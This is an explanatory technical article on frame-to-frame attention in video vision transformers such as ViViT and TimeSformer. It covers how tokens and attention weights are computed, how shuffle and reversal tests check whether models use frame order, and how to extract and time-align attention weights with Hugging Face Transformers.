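# Frame-to-frame attention in video vision transformers: extracting it, mapping it onto the video and testing what it shows

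## How a video transformer turns frames into attention weights

A video vision transformer is a neural network that takes in a short run of video frames, called a clip, and usually returns a label for the action in it. It cuts the clip into small blocks, represents each block by a vector (a list of numbers), and repeatedly updates every vector by mixing in information from the others. The attention weights are numbers between 0 and 1 that set the proportions of this mixing. Anyone who runs the model can save them, and they correspond to identifiable places and moments in the video, so they can seem to record how the model arrived at its label.

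Bowling is a convenient test case because its phases come in a fixed order: run-up, release, roll and impact. The test is whether the attention weights of a model that labels a clip "bowling" show that it followed those phases in order. Chereddy (2026), in *Attention Gathers, MLPs Compose*, ran an openly available model on two ten-second videos, one ending in a strike and the other in the gutter, and the model labelled both "bowling". Chereddy then overlaid the weights from one small part of the network on the frames. In the strike video, the weights fell along the ball's path around frame 10 and on the pins at frame 15. In the other video, they fell on the gutter at frame 5 and later on the untouched pins.

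A model that follows the action could produce pictures like these, but so could one that picks out balls and pins in each frame separately and ignores the order of the frames. Telling the two apart requires knowing what goes into an attention weight, which depends on how the model is built.

### From frames to tokens

The bowling experiment uses ViViT, the Video Vision Transformer, from Google Research. In *ViViT* (2021), Arnab, Dehghani and colleagues adapted it from the Vision Transformer (ViT), a network that cuts a still image into square patches and turns each patch into one vector, called a token. They considered two ways of turning video into tokens.

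Uniform frame sampling takes frames at even intervals, cuts each one into patches as if it were a separate photograph, and strings all the tokens together. Tubelet embedding cuts blocks that extend through time as well as across the picture. If a tubelet is t frames deep, h pixels high and w pixels wide, a clip of T frames of H × W pixels gives

n_t = ⌊T/t⌋, n_h = ⌊H/h⌋, n_w = ⌊W/w⌋

positions along time, height and width, where the brackets mean rounding down. The version that Chereddy used, ViViT-B/16x2, has tubelets of 16 × 16 pixels over 2 frames. One tubelet holds 16 × 16 × 2 × 3 = 1,536 colour values, and a learned linear map turns these into a token of 768 numbers. A clip of 32 frames at 224 × 224 pixels becomes 16 time slices of 14 × 14 = 196 tokens each, or 3,136 tokens.

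Tubelets limit the time resolution of any frame-to-frame map to one slice, because each tubelet combines pixels from two neighbouring frames into one token before attention. Motion between those two frames can therefore affect the model without appearing as attention from one to the other.

Tubelets improve accuracy slightly, but the gain depends on how the linear map is initialized. Arnab and colleagues compared tubelets four frames deep with frame sampling, using the same number of tokens for each. Tubelets reached 79.2% accuracy against 78.5% for frame sampling, but only when the linear map initially used just one frame of each tubelet. With random initialization, tubelets reached 73.2%.

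Attention doesn't take the order of tokens into account, so rearranging the tokens only rearranges the results. The model therefore adds a position embedding to each token, which is a learned vector for the token's place in the clip. ViViT starts from a network trained on still images, and Arnab and colleagues copied that network's position embeddings into every time slice. When training on video begins, tokens at the same spot in the picture have the same position embedding in every time slice, so the model has to learn any distinction between early and late from that training.

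The sequence begins with an additional token, the classification token, which does not correspond to any part of the video. It starts as the same learned vector for every clip and gathers information layer by layer. After the last layer, a linear classifier turns it into one score, or logit, for each possible label. (Some designs omit this token and average all the final tokens instead.) Chereddy's bowling overlays show only which parts of the video the classification token attended to. Finding which moments attended to which other moments requires the weights among the video tokens.

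### Inside a layer

ViViT-B has 12 layers of identical build. If z stands for the tokens that enter a layer, the layer computes

y = MSA(LN(z)) + z

and then passes on

MLP(LN(y)) + y.

LN is layer normalisation, which rescales the numbers in each token to a standard range. MSA is multi-head self-attention. MLP is a multilayer perceptron, here two linear maps with a non-linear function between them, applied to each token separately. Attention is therefore the only step that passes information between tokens.

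The "+ z" and "+ y" are residual connections, which add each step's output to the token that entered the step. A token therefore keeps its earlier content even if its attention weight on itself is zero. The attention weights don't reflect these connections or what the MLP does afterwards.

For attention proper, three learned linear maps produce a query, a key and a value from each token. Stacked into matrices Q, K and V, they enter the formula

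Attention(Q, K, V) = softmax(QKᵀ/√d_k) V.

The product QKᵀ contains the dot product of every query with every key, found by multiplying the two vectors entry by entry and adding the results. A large dot product means a good match. Dividing each dot product by the square root of d_k, the number of entries in each query or key, keeps the scores from growing merely because the vectors are long. For each query, the softmax function raises e (about 2.718) to the power of each score and divides by the total, which gives positive attention weights that add up to 1. The output for each query is the average of all the value vectors, weighted by these attention weights.

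In a toy example with d_k = 4, the model compares the query q = (2, 0, 1, 1), from a token at the moment of impact, with three keys, one from each of three phases of the throw. The last two rows show how one component of each value vector contributes to the output.

| | Run-up | Release | Impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | (0, 3, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 0, 0) | (1, 0, 1, 1) |
| Dot product with q | 0 | 2 | 4 |
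| Divided by √4 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| e to that power | 1.00 | 2.72 | 7.39 |
| Attention weight | 0.09 | 0.24 | 0.67 |
| First number of the value | 4 | 10 | 0 |
| Contribution to the output | 0.4 | 2.4 | 0 |

A heat map of these weights would be brightest at the impact, which receives two thirds of the attention. Yet the impact token contributes nothing to this number, while the release token contributes most of it with less than a quarter of the weight. This is because each token's contribution is its weight multiplied by its value.

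Each query's attention weights also add up to 1, whatever the clip contains. A query that matches no key well still divides this total among the available keys, so a high weight means only that one key matched better than the others.

Each layer of ViViT-B runs 12 of these computations, called heads, in parallel. Each head has its own linear maps for queries, keys and values. A token's 768 numbers divide into 64 per head, so √d_k is 8. The layer joins the 12 results end to end and mixes them with one more linear map. With 12 layers of 12 heads, the model produces 144 sets of attention weights for each clip.

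A layer has many heads because the softmax gives each token only one set of shares per head. A token on the ball may need information from both its surroundings in the same frame and the same spot a moment earlier, and in a single head these would compete for shares of one total. Trained networks divide these roles between heads in roughly this way. *Beyond Head Importance* (Yang, Liu and Nie, 2026) measures how far in space and time each head reaches in V-JEPA, a video transformer from Meta. It shows one head whose attention stays, on average, close to the query's position in the picture, and another whose attention stays close to it in time. Maps from two heads in the same layer can therefore look quite different on the same clip.

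### Which tokens may attend to which

In the design described so far, every token can attend to every other. The number of weights therefore grows with the square of the number of tokens, which requires a lot of computation for video. Arnab and colleagues built three designs that need less computation, alongside the full one. The designs differ in which attention weights exist.

Their Model 1 uses joint space-time attention. All tokens of the clip form one sequence, so a token on the ball at release can attend directly to a token on the pins at impact. The bowling study uses a checkpoint (the file of trained weights) of this type. The model doesn't produce a frame-to-frame matrix directly, so an analyst computes one by adding up the weights that each token gives to all the tokens of a slice, then averaging over the attending tokens.

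Model 2, the factorised encoder, consists of two transformers in a row. The first processes each time slice separately and reduces it to a single vector. The second receives only these vectors and relates them to one another, so its attention weights form a frame-to-frame matrix without further computation. These weights lack spatial detail because each one connects two slice summaries. The weight between slices 3 and 12, for example, can't show whether the ball, the bowler or the colour of the lane was responsible.

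Model 3, factorised self-attention, keeps one stack of layers but splits the attention in each. Tokens first attend to the others in their own slice, then to the tokens at the same spot in the other slices. No single weight therefore connects a moving ball at two different places and times. If the ball travels from left to right, temporal attention at its starting spot covers only empty lane a moment later, so information about the ball has to travel in two steps, one through space and one through time. Model 3 also has no classification token, so an overlay like Chereddy's is impossible without changes.

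Model 4 makes the same split between heads. In every layer, half the heads attend only within the slice and the other half only across time at the same spot, so a 12-head network has only six heads per layer that attend across time.

In the same year, another group introduced TimeSformer, which is similar to Model 3, in *Is Space-Time Attention All You Need for Video Understanding?* (Bertasius, Wang and Torresani, 2021). TimeSformer cuts single frames into patches and uses "divided attention", in which each patch attends first across time at the same position, then across space within its frame. Unlike Model 3, it has a classification token, which serves as an additional key in both steps. This token receives some of the attention, so the weights that a patch gives to the frames add up to less than 1. With 8 frames of 196 patches each, divided attention needs 196 + 8 + 2 = 206 comparisons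 per patch, while joint attention needs 1,569.

The table gives the matrices each design produces per head and layer, excluding the classification token. The ViViT rows assume 16 slices of 196 tokens.

| Design | Attention matrices | Frame-to-frame matrix |
|---|---|---|
| ViViT 1, joint | one of 3,136 × 3,136 | computed: add up over each slice, then average |
| ViViT 2, factorised encoder | first part: 16 of 196 × 196; second part: one of 16 × 16 | exists directly in the second part |
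| ViViT 3, factorised self-attention | 16 of 196 × 196, then 196 of 16 × 16 | one per spot; average for a single matrix |
| ViViT 4, split heads | spatial heads: 16 of 196 × 196; temporal heads: 196 of 16 × 16 | one per spot, in the temporal heads only |
| TimeSformer, divided | 196 of 8 × 8, then 8 of 196 × 196 | one per spot; average for a single matrix |

No design is clearly the most accurate. On Kinetics-400, a standard collection of action videos, Arnab and colleagues measured 80.0% for joint attention (Model 1) and 78.8%, 77.4% and 76.3% for Models 2 to 4. On the same data, Bertasius and colleagues found that divided attention did better than joint attention, at 78.0% against 77.4%. They attributed the advantage to the additional parameters (adjustable numbers) that come with separate steps for time and space. That explanation doesn't fit the ViViT results well, because Model 3 also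 has more parameters than Model 1 but was less accurate. The two teams used different numbers of frames and trained their models differently, which may well have affected the order.

### Two datasets

What a model learns about frame order depends on whether predicting its training labels requires knowing that order. Two datasets that are common in this field differ in this respect.

Kay, Carreira and colleagues (2017), in *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset*, collected 306,245 clips of about ten seconds, each from a different YouTube video, in 400 classes of human action. The "bowling" class has 1,079 clips. They searched YouTube for titles that matched an action, then ran an image classifier over the individual frames. They cut out five seconds on either side of its strongest responses, so nearly every clip is centred on a frame that the classifier had matched to the action. Crowdworkers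 then confirmed that the action was there.

Kay and colleagues considered whether this procedure might reduce the variety of the clips, but were not very concerned because each clip contains hundreds of other frames. The procedure seems more of a problem for questions about frame order, because it favours videos in which a single frame is enough to identify the action.

Kinetics classes differ in how well motion alone identifies them. Kay and colleagues compared a network that received only motion with one that received only still frames. The motion network was 5.3 times as accurate as the still-frame network on "rock scissors paper", but on "making a sandwich" the same ratio rounded to zero.

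Something-Something v2 takes the opposite approach. Goyal, Ebrahimi Kahou and colleagues (2017), in *The "something something" video database for learning and evaluating visual common sense*, gave crowdworkers templates such as "Dropping [something] into [something]" and asked them to film themselves performing the action with objects of their choice. The templates came in groups of near-identical actions. One group distinguishes between poking an object so lightly that it hardly moves, so that it moves slightly, and until it falls over. Other groups pair an action with pretending to do it, such as putting something behind something and only pretending to.

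Goyal and colleagues did this to stop networks from guessing the action from the type of object or the position of a hand. The second version of the dataset, which Qualcomm distributes, has 220,847 videos and 174 labels. The labels include "Pushing something from left to right" and "Pushing something from right to left", and a single frame from the middle of either kind of video could fit both labels.

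TimeSformer shows that the benefit of attention across time depends on the dataset. Without it, the model reached 76.9% accuracy on Kinetics-400, about one point below its best design, but on Something-Something v2 accuracy fell from 59.5% to 36.6%. A network trained only on Kinetics, as the bowling model was, can therefore do well without learning much about the order of events. An orderly-looking attention map from such a network deserves more suspicion than the same map from one trained on Something-Something.

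On Kinetics, ViViT's attention also cannot connect moments in different clips of the same video. A clip usually consists of 32 frames, taking every second frame of a video with 25 frames per second, so it covers about 2.6 seconds. To classify a ten-second video, Arnab and colleagues ran the model on four clips separately and averaged the scores. If the run-up falls in the first clip and the impact in the third, no frame-to-frame matrix can contain both, however well the model has learned the action.

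### The models in use in 2026

ViViT is no longer the strongest video transformer. Its best accuracy on Something-Something v2 was 65.9%. *V-JEPA 2* (Assran, Bardes and colleagues, 2025) reports 77.3% for a model that Meta trained on more than a million hours of video to predict an internal representation of the parts missing from its input. *V-JEPA 2.1* (Mur-Labadia, Muckley and colleagues, March 2026) reports 77.7% for the model's successor. *VideoMAE V2* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2023) reports 77.0% on the same benchmark and 90.0% on Kinetics-400 for a model that learned by reconstructing missing pixels.

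These figures are not directly comparable because Wang and colleagues went on to train the whole network on the labelled data, while Assran and colleagues left theirs frozen and trained only a small classifier, called a probe, on top of it. Assran and colleagues list 56.1% for a frozen VideoMAE V2 on Something-Something v2.

Current studies of attention heads tend to examine these networks. Yang and colleagues (November 2026) studied V-JEPA, V-JEPA 2 and both generations of VideoMAE, in versions with 24 layers of 16 heads. VideoMAE V2 uses joint space-time attention, and according to *V-JEPA-LM* (2026) so does V-JEPA 2.1. A frame-to-frame matrix therefore has to be computed from the full set of weights, as with ViViT's Model 1, though the dimensions differ. For instance, the V-JEPA 2 version examined in *Feature Visualization Recovers Known Cortical Selectivity from TRIBE v2* (2026) turns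 64 frames into 32 slices of 256 tokens. The label is also produced differently. In V-JEPA 2 it depends on the probe, which has its own learned query, so an equivalent of the classification-token overlay would have to use the probe's weights.

ViViT is still useful as a test model. Its trained weights are free to download from Hugging Face, a public repository of models, and it is small by current standards, with a classification token and joint attention in a single stack of 12 layers. Chereddy chose it in 2026 to study the internal mechanism. Findings on ViViT may not carry over to the larger networks, which differ from it in training as well as size, so each finding needs to be checked.

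*V-JEPA-LM* notes that the video encoders of several widely used open models that answer questions about video, including Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5, attend only within one frame or one pair of frames. These encoders therefore have no attention across time to extract, and only the language model that receives their output can relate distant moments.

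## Checking first whether the model uses the order of frames

Before mapping which frames attend to which, it is worth checking whether their order affects the label. Suppose that a model labels a clip "bowling" with the same confidence however the frames are rearranged. The label then depends on which frames the clip contains and not on their order. The attention weights may still form an orderly progression from run-up to impact, but the model would have produced the label without that pattern, so the pattern can't show that the label depends on a learned sequence.

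It could still show something weaker. A network can register the order of events and still be able to label the shuffled video from the pins alone. *Watch, Don't Glance* (2026), a benchmark of computer-generated videos, cautions that a model that does no better on ordered frames than on shuffled ones may still be processing temporal information. The shuffle test shows whether the label depends on order, which is usually what people want to learn from an attention map.

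### Four versions of each clip

The test involves running the model on four versions of each clip. The table shows them for ViViT-B/16x2, which groups 32 frames into 16 time slices of two. The last two columns illustrate two possible outcomes with made-up probabilities for the correct label, which is "bowling" for a model trained on Kinetics and "Moving something and something closer to each other" for a model trained on Something-Something v2.

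| Version | Order of frames | "Bowling" | "Moving closer" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1, 2, 3, 4, … 31, 32 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Shuffled in whole tubelets | 19, 20, 5, 6, … 11, 12 | 0.94 | 0.46 |
| Reversed | 32, 31, 30, … 2, 1 | 0.95 | 0.04 |
| One frame repeated | 16, 16, 16, … 16 | 0.91 | 0.41 |

The bowling clip keeps its label even as a still picture, so its attention map can't support a claim about frame order. The other clip's label does depend on order, because the two objects move apart when the clip runs backwards. A model that follows the order should then favour the label "Moving something and something away from each other".

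Shuffling has to keep the two frames of each tubelet together. If an analyst shuffles all 32 frames individually, the chance that a given tubelet still contains an original pair in the right order is 16/(32 × 31), or 1 in 62. Nearly every token then combines two unrelated moments, and accuracy may fall because the tokens themselves are damaged. This effect can be small, as in *ORDO* (Luan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), where keeping pairs of frames intact recovered only about 1.5 points of accuracy compared with a full shuffle. Those models answered questions about video, and a video classifier with two-frame tubelets could be affected more.

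The frames also have to be shuffled before the model adds its position embeddings. Otherwise each token keeps its original position embedding, and the classification token's output in a joint-attention model is exactly the same as without shuffling. An analyst who makes this mistake will conclude that the model ignores order even if it doesn't.

Accuracy is too coarse a measure for a single clip, because the predicted label can stay the same while its probability falls from 0.96 to 0.50. It makes sense to record both accuracy and probability, and to average over several random orders. Rahman (2026), in *What Does a Temporal Benchmark Score Measure?*, used three random orders per condition on two benchmarks and treated differences below about 2.5 points as noise. Rahman also tested models that answer written questions by replacing the frames with blank ones. The models still correctly answered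 about half of the questions about which action a video shows, compared with 29% for guessing, so the wording of the questions and answers accounted for much of that score.

### What shuffling did to earlier models

The best-known results come from *Time Is MattEr* (Yun, Kim and colleagues, 2022), which tested publicly available video transformers trained on Something-Something v2. It compared how often the top label was correct on the original videos and on the same videos with their frames shuffled.

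| Model | Frames | Original | Shuffled | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeSformer | 8 | 59.1% | 46.4% | 12.7 |
| TimeSformer-HR | 16 | 61.8% | 49.7% | 12.1 |
| TimeSformer-L | 64 | 62.0% | 55.1% | 6.9 |
| Motionformer | 16 | 66.5% | 43.9% | 22.6 |
| Motionformer-L | 32 | 68.1% | 40.7% | 27.4 |

Yun and colleagues concluded that video transformers are biased towards spatial information. This fits TimeSformer-L well, since it keeps almost nine tenths of its accuracy when the frames are shuffled, but it fits Motionformer-L poorly, since that model loses two fifths. Motionformer's attention is designed to follow a moving point from frame to frame, which may explain why it depends more on order. But Motionformer also uses tubelets two frames deep, while TimeSformer cuts up single frames. Yun and colleagues describe shuffling individual frames, so some of Motionformer's larger drop may come from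 tubelets that combine frames that weren't originally adjacent.

How much a model relies on frame order depends on its training as well as its design. When Yun and colleagues trained an eight-frame TimeSformer themselves, shuffling the frames cut its accuracy from 62.1% to 41.3%, a much larger drop than in the public version. A shuffle result for one checkpoint therefore doesn't carry over to others of the same design.

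Yun and colleagues found almost no change when they shuffled the frames on a tenth of Kinetics-400. In *VidConv*, Nguyen, Huynh and colleagues (2022) report results for five networks on both datasets, and they also reversed the frames. TimeSformer and Swin-B are transformers, UniFormer combines attention with convolution (small filters that slide over the input), and TSM and VidConv use only convolution.

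| Model | Kinetics: original | Reversed | Shuffled | Something-Something: original | Reversed | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TimeSformer | 78.0% | 78.0% | 78.0% | 59.5% | 28.9% | 46.0% |
| Swin-B | 80.6% | 80.2% | 77.6% | 69.6% | 30.7% | 25.0% |
| UniFormer | 80.8% | 80.4% | 76.9% | 67.7% | 23.7% | 16.0% |
| TSM | 71.8% | 71.7% | 70.7% | 60.6% | 19.2% | 25.0% |
| VidConv | 78.2% | 78.1% | 78.1% | 64.4% | 25.4% | 40.2% |

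On Kinetics, TimeSformer's accuracy is the same in all three conditions. On Something-Something v2, reversing the frames lowers its accuracy by 30.6 points, more than twice the drop from shuffling. A reversed video of two objects approaching each other looks like two objects moving apart, so a model that relies on order will give it the wrong label. The shuffle result alone would have understated how much TimeSformer uses order.

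Shuffling the frames lowers the performance of Swin-B and UniFormer more than reversing them does, even on Kinetics. Reversal preserves the smooth movement between neighbouring frames, which shuffling destroys. These two networks may therefore depend on smooth movement over short intervals without depending on the order of the longer phases of an action. This distinction matters for a claim about run-up, release, roll and impact, because those are longer phases.

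### ViViT with its temporal attention removed

Arnab and colleagues made a related comparison for ViViT's factorised encoder, in which a second transformer relates the slices to one another. They trained a version that averages the slice vectors instead. An average is the same in any order, so this version can't use order beyond the two frames within a tubelet. It reached 75.8% on Kinetics-400, 3.0 points below the full design. On Epic Kitchens, a collection of first-person cooking videos, the difference was 4.9 points (38.8% against 43.7%).

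Even these differences may not come entirely from order, because attention can also give more weight to informative slices wherever they occur. One layer of temporal attention raised the Kinetics result to 78.6%, and eleven more added only 0.3 points. Unlike a shuffle test, this comparison involves two separately trained networks, so it indicates how much temporal attention can add on a dataset, but not whether a particular checkpoint uses order on a particular clip.

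ViViT's position embeddings are another reason to run the test on the checkpoint itself. They start out identical for all time slices, and until training makes them differ, shuffling whole slices does not change the output of the joint-attention model. A quick first check is to compare the trained embeddings for the same spot in different slices. If they are still identical, the model cannot use the order of the slices.

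### Why a large drop is weaker evidence than it looks

Shuffling the frames doesn't reduce the accuracy of a model that ignores their order, but a drop in accuracy is less reliable evidence that a model uses order to recognise actions. Yun and colleagues trained TimeSformer with an additional objective that pushed it towards equal probabilities for all labels whenever its input was shuffled. The model learned to react to shuffling, and its accuracy on shuffled Something-Something videos fell from 41.3% to 10.9%, but its accuracy on the original videos rose only from 62.1% to 62.7%.

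Yun and colleagues also trained models on two small subsets, following an earlier division of the labels into temporal classes, which require knowing the frame order, and static classes, which don't. On the six temporal classes, which involve lifting things and moving two objects relative to each other, shuffling the frames reduced ordinary TimeSformer's accuracy from 84.9% to 57.0%. On the 16 static classes, its accuracy was 84.1% with or without shuffling. When they added the objective for shuffled clips and another that rewarded predicting frame order, a 46-point gap between ordered and shuffled clips appeared on the static classes too.

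Reversing the frames is a better test, because we can predict which answer a model should switch to if it uses their order. Luan and colleagues tested this with TOMATO, a benchmark of motion in video, on questions whose answers become their exact opposite when the clip is reversed, such as speeding up and slowing down. The language model Qwen3.5-9B chose the opposite answer on 19.9% of the reversed clips. After training on 4,000 synthetic clips designed to require frame order, it did so on 54.5%.

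A model that responds correctly to frame order may be getting the order from the position codes and not from the pictures. Rahman tested this by reversing the frames while keeping each frame's original position code. Qwen3-VL described the reversed event. Molmo2, a model from another family, described the event as it had originally happened, although it described backwards videos correctly when the position codes agreed with the frames. Both models had scored about 20 points higher with the full video than with one frame, so an ordinary accuracy test would not have distinguished them.

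### Where in the network order can be read off

The shuffle test checks whether the order of frames affects the label. To find out which layers carry information about order, researchers train a probe, a small classifier, on the network's internal values while leaving the network unchanged. Yun and colleagues averaged the tokens of each moment and trained a linear probe to predict its place in the sequence. In Motionformer, the probe was right 99.5% of the time at the third of 12 layers, but only 45.6% at the last.

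They interpreted this as temporal information vanishing with depth. The high early figure means less than it seems, however, because a probe can read the place from a token's position embedding alone, and could do so equally well on a shuffled clip. The later decline is more informative. When Yun and colleagues added the position embeddings again before every layer in a variant of TimeSformer, the probe still reached only 27.8% at the last layer.

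In *Tracing the Arrow of Time*, Han, Cheng and colleagues (2026) trained a probe to tell whether a clip was running forwards or backwards. The position embeddings are the same in both cases, so the probe can't succeed by reading them alone. Han and colleagues trained it on Something-Something v2 and tested it on videos of irreversible events. With two sizes of V-JEPA, its accuracy was 85.0% and 88.8%, close to the 89.2% that people achieved. With encoders that process frames separately, including those of Qwen2-VL and Qwen2.5-VL, it stayed at about 50%, which is chance. They also probed the layers of InternVideo2, another video encoder, and found the information about direction in its early layers.

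Recent evidence on V-JEPA 2 and VideoMAE V2 concerns motion more than frame order. Musa, Forghani and colleagues, in *What, Where, and How*, could read camera movement from both models most reliably at 60 to 70% of their depth, or roughly layers 14 to 17 in a 24-layer network. Probes for intuitive physics stayed near chance. Cudlenco, Masala and Leordeanu (2026), in *GTASA*, recorded scenes in a game engine and tested whether a probe could detect that a person had turned. The probe was right about 81% of the time with either model, but only 59% with DINOv2, an encoder trained on still images. A separate shuffle test is needed to determine whether the order of an action's phases affects these models' labels.

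These findings suggest that mapping only the final layer is risky. If the model uses frame order in earlier layers, the final map may contain no trace of it, and an analyst could wrongly conclude that the model ignores order. Assran and colleagues found that giving a classifier for V-JEPA 2 tokens from four encoder layers instead of one raised its accuracy from 82.9% to 86.7% on Diving-48 (types of dive) and from 96.1% to 97.6% on Jester (hand gestures).

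A stronger objection applies to ViViT's joint-attention design, in which the final layer's frame-to-frame matrix can't affect the label, however orderly it looks. The model predicts the label from the classification token alone. In the last layer, that token collects information from the video tokens as they enter the layer, so the information the video tokens collect from one another in that layer is never used.

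A probe may also find information that plays no part in the model's answer. Luan and colleagues trained probes on Qwen3.5-9B to tell accelerating objects from decelerating ones, using 164 clips. Probes on the token from which the model produces its answer were 83% accurate at the fourth layer but only 60% accurate at the final layer. When the model had to choose between the two words, it was right 52% of the time.

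### Do video-language models use order?

Two studies from 2026 seem to disagree about whether models use the order of frames. In *Why Do Vision Language Models Struggle To Recognize Human Emotions?*, Agarwal, Tsaftaris and colleagues (2026) shuffled the frames in videos of facial expressions. They scored models by F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that combines how many cases of an emotion a model finds with how often it is right when it names that emotion. Two specialised video classifiers lost about 15% of their score. Qwen2.5-VL's score barely changed, going from 0.245 to 0.251 on one dataset and from 0.455 to 0.453 on the other. Agarwal and colleagues concluded that models like Qwen2.5-VL treat a video as an unordered bag of frames.

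Low scores can't fully explain the result, because on the easier dataset Qwen3-VL scored 0.551 with ordered frames, almost as much as one of the specialised classifiers, and 0.554 with shuffled ones. But the conclusion is too general. Luan and colleagues tested Qwen3-VL on TVBench, a benchmark designed so that its questions can't be answered from single frames or shuffled videos. The model's accuracy fell from 53.9% to 41.2% when the frames were shuffled and to 31.9% when they were reversed. So the model can use frame order, but it apparently doesn't when it names emotions.

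Larger and newer models also depend on frame order when the questions require it. In *Watch, Don't Glance*, shuffling 16 frames lowered the scores of Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and Gemma-4-31B by about 10 points each, and by more on questions about motion. The smaller Gemma-4-12B lost 1.5 points, but it had scored only 15.4 before shuffling, on a scale adjusted for guessing.

The type of question can matter more than the model. On TempCompass, a benchmark with several kinds of temporal question, Rahman found that showing frames in the correct order added 37 points on questions about how an object's properties change, in both Qwen3-VL and Molmo2. A model can also benefit from seeing several frames without relying much on their order. On questions about speed, scores were 11 points higher with the full video than with a single frame, but shuffling the frames lowered them by at most 5 points.

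### Choosing the model and the clips

Luan and colleagues give a precise criterion for when a label requires order. Let M(V) be the frames of video V as an unordered collection. For two labels c and c′, order is necessary if

P(M(V) | c) = P(M(V) | c′),

that is, if any given collection of frames is equally likely under either label. No classifier that receives only the unordered frames can then do better than always choosing the more common label. Pairs of actions that turn into each other under reversal come closest to meeting this condition in ordinary footage.

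The criterion applies to a pair of labels, so whether recognizing an action requires frame order depends on the other labels available. The static classes that Yun and colleagues used include "Poking something so that it falls over", although it describes a sequence of events. Their subset has no other poking class, so a fallen object may be enough to identify this one. Similarly, in Kinetics the model has to distinguish "bowling" from 399 other activities, none of which is bowling with the events in a different order.

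*Unbiasing through Textual Descriptions* (Shvetsova, Nagrani and colleagues, 2025) provides subsets of existing video datasets with much of the bias towards recognisable objects and single frames removed. These subsets are a useful source of clips, but as the speed questions show, a clip that needs several frames still has to pass a shuffle test. Clips with a visible clock or scoreboard are best avoided, because a model can use it to work out the original order of shuffled frames.

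It is reasonable to start with a checkpoint trained on labels that include reversal pairs, such as those in Something-Something v2, and to check that shuffling the frames lowers its accuracy on those pairs by clearly more than accuracy varies between random orders. The test clips to keep are those that the model labels correctly in the original order, labels incorrectly when the whole clip is replaced with copies of any one frame, and gives the opposite label when played backwards. A bowling clip that fails these tests is still useful for comparison. If its map has the same orderly pattern as the maps of the clips that pass, the pattern is not evidence that the model has learned a sequence.

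## Extracting the weights and aligning them with the frames

After the order tests, an analyst runs the model on the chosen clips again and saves the attention weights. A convenient example is the open checkpoint google/vivit-b-16x2-kinetics400, which runs in Transformers, Hugging Face's code library. A network trained only on Kinetics is unlikely to show learned sequences, but the same steps apply to other networks with joint attention, and only the dimensions change.

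Each saved weight is identified by a layer, a head and two token numbers. Most mistakes happen in converting these numbers into places and times in the video, and they are hard to notice because a misaligned heat map can look as convincing as a correct one.

### Choosing and preparing the frames

The model takes exactly 32 frames, so most of a ten-second video has to be left out. The example code in Hugging Face's documentation page *Video Vision Transformer (ViViT)* picks a random starting point and takes 32 frames from there. It sets a random seed at the beginning, but a second call in the same session still returns a different clip. The original, shuffled and reversed versions have to contain the same frames for their maps to be comparable, so the simplest fix is to choose the 32 frame numbers once, save the list and reuse it.

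The list is also needed for converting slices into times. Suppose that a video has f frames per second and that the clip starts at source frame s and takes every r-th frame. Slice k, counting from 0, then combines two frames from the times

(s + 2kr)/f and (s + (2k + 1)r)/f

in seconds, and each slice spans 2r/f seconds. For a clip that starts at frame 50 of a 25-frame-per-second video and takes every second frame, slice 9 combines source frames 86 and 88, at 3.44 and 3.52 seconds.

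The table shows how much the times depend on the sampling. The first row is ViViT's usual setting for Kinetics. The next two come from Hugging Face's examples, which use different spacings for the bare model and the version with a classifier.

| Sampling | Time between frames | One slice | Whole clip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every 2nd frame at 25 per second | 0.08 s | 0.16 s | 2.56 s |
| Every frame at 30 per second | 0.03 s | 0.07 s | 1.07 s |
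| Every 4th frame at 30 per second | 0.13 s | 0.27 s | 4.27 s |
| 32 frames spread over 10 seconds | 0.31 s | 0.63 s | 10 s |

Spreading the frames over the whole video brings the run-up and the impact into one clip, but it also makes movement appear about four times as fast as it did in training. That alone may change how the model responds, so anyone who samples this way should check that the model still labels the clips correctly.

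Readers need the sampling rule to convert the frame numbers in a published overlay to times. If the frame numbers in Chereddy's strike overlay refer to sampled frames, frames 10 and 15 are 0.4 seconds apart under the first rule in the table and 1.6 seconds apart under the last.

Hugging Face's sampling of every fourth frame isn't perfectly even either. The code places 32 points over 128 frames, including both ends, so the points are 128/31, or about 4.13, frames apart, and it rounds each position down to a whole frame number. Three of the 31 steps are five frames long as a result, and slice 12 starts 99 frames into the clip instead of 96. The difference is only a tenth of a second, but using the saved list avoids it. For videos with a variable frame rate, the timestamps stored in the file are more reliable than any formula.

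The model also receives only the central part of each frame. By default, Hugging Face's processor resizes each frame so that its shorter side is 256 pixels, then keeps only the central 224 × 224 pixels. In a 1,280 × 720 video, the crop covers the central 630 × 630 pixels of the original, or 43% of the frame. A bowler near the left edge may have no token, and no attention map can then show whether the bowler mattered.

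The colour values also need checking. The default processor first rescales them from 0–255 to a range from −1 to 1. It then subtracts a mean and divides by a standard deviation. With the library's standard constants of 0.5 for both, the final range is −3 to 1. A checkpoint's own settings file can turn off the second step. The model card, which Hugging Face wrote because Arnab and colleagues had not, has no details of sampling or preprocessing. Users can check the preprocessing by printing the processor's settings and the smallest and largest values that enter the model, and by running a few clips with known labels. Checking the predictions requires the numbered list of Kinetics classes, because the example code prints the predicted label as "LABEL_116".

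### Making the model return its weights

The Transformers library has an option for returning attention weights, `output_attentions=True`, but it may return nothing under the default settings. In the forum thread *Attentions not returned from transformers ViT model when using output_attentions=True*, a user of the still-image model reported a list of 12 empty entries, one per layer. Setting `attn_implementation="eager"` solved the problem.

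The cause is that Transformers normally leaves the computation of attention to a function in PyTorch, the library on which it builds. According to PyTorch's *torch.nn.functional.scaled_dot_product_attention*, this function returns the output of attention but not the weights. It can use fused kernels, which are programs for graphics processors that carry out all the steps of attention together. A fused kernel works through the attention matrix in small blocks, adding each block's contribution to the output and discarding its weights, so the complete matrix is never in memory.

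An early version of the function could return the weights, but the developers removed that option before the release of PyTorch 2.0. They explained in PyTorch's *Update SDPA API and make function Public* that fused kernels save memory by not storing the weights, so a fast version was unlikely ever to support the option. When Hugging Face tested ViViT on a single clip, PyTorch's function increased speed by 15% and cut memory use by more than half.

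The "eager" setting makes Transformers compute the full matrix instead. According to Hugging Face's *Attention backends*, an analyst can choose it when loading the model or switch to it later with `set_attn_implementation`. ViViT should then return 12 arrays, one per layer, each with dimensions 1 × 12 × 3,137 × 3,137 (clip, heads, queries, keys). Hugging Face's documentation for the version with a classifier misleadingly lists the third dimension as the patch size.

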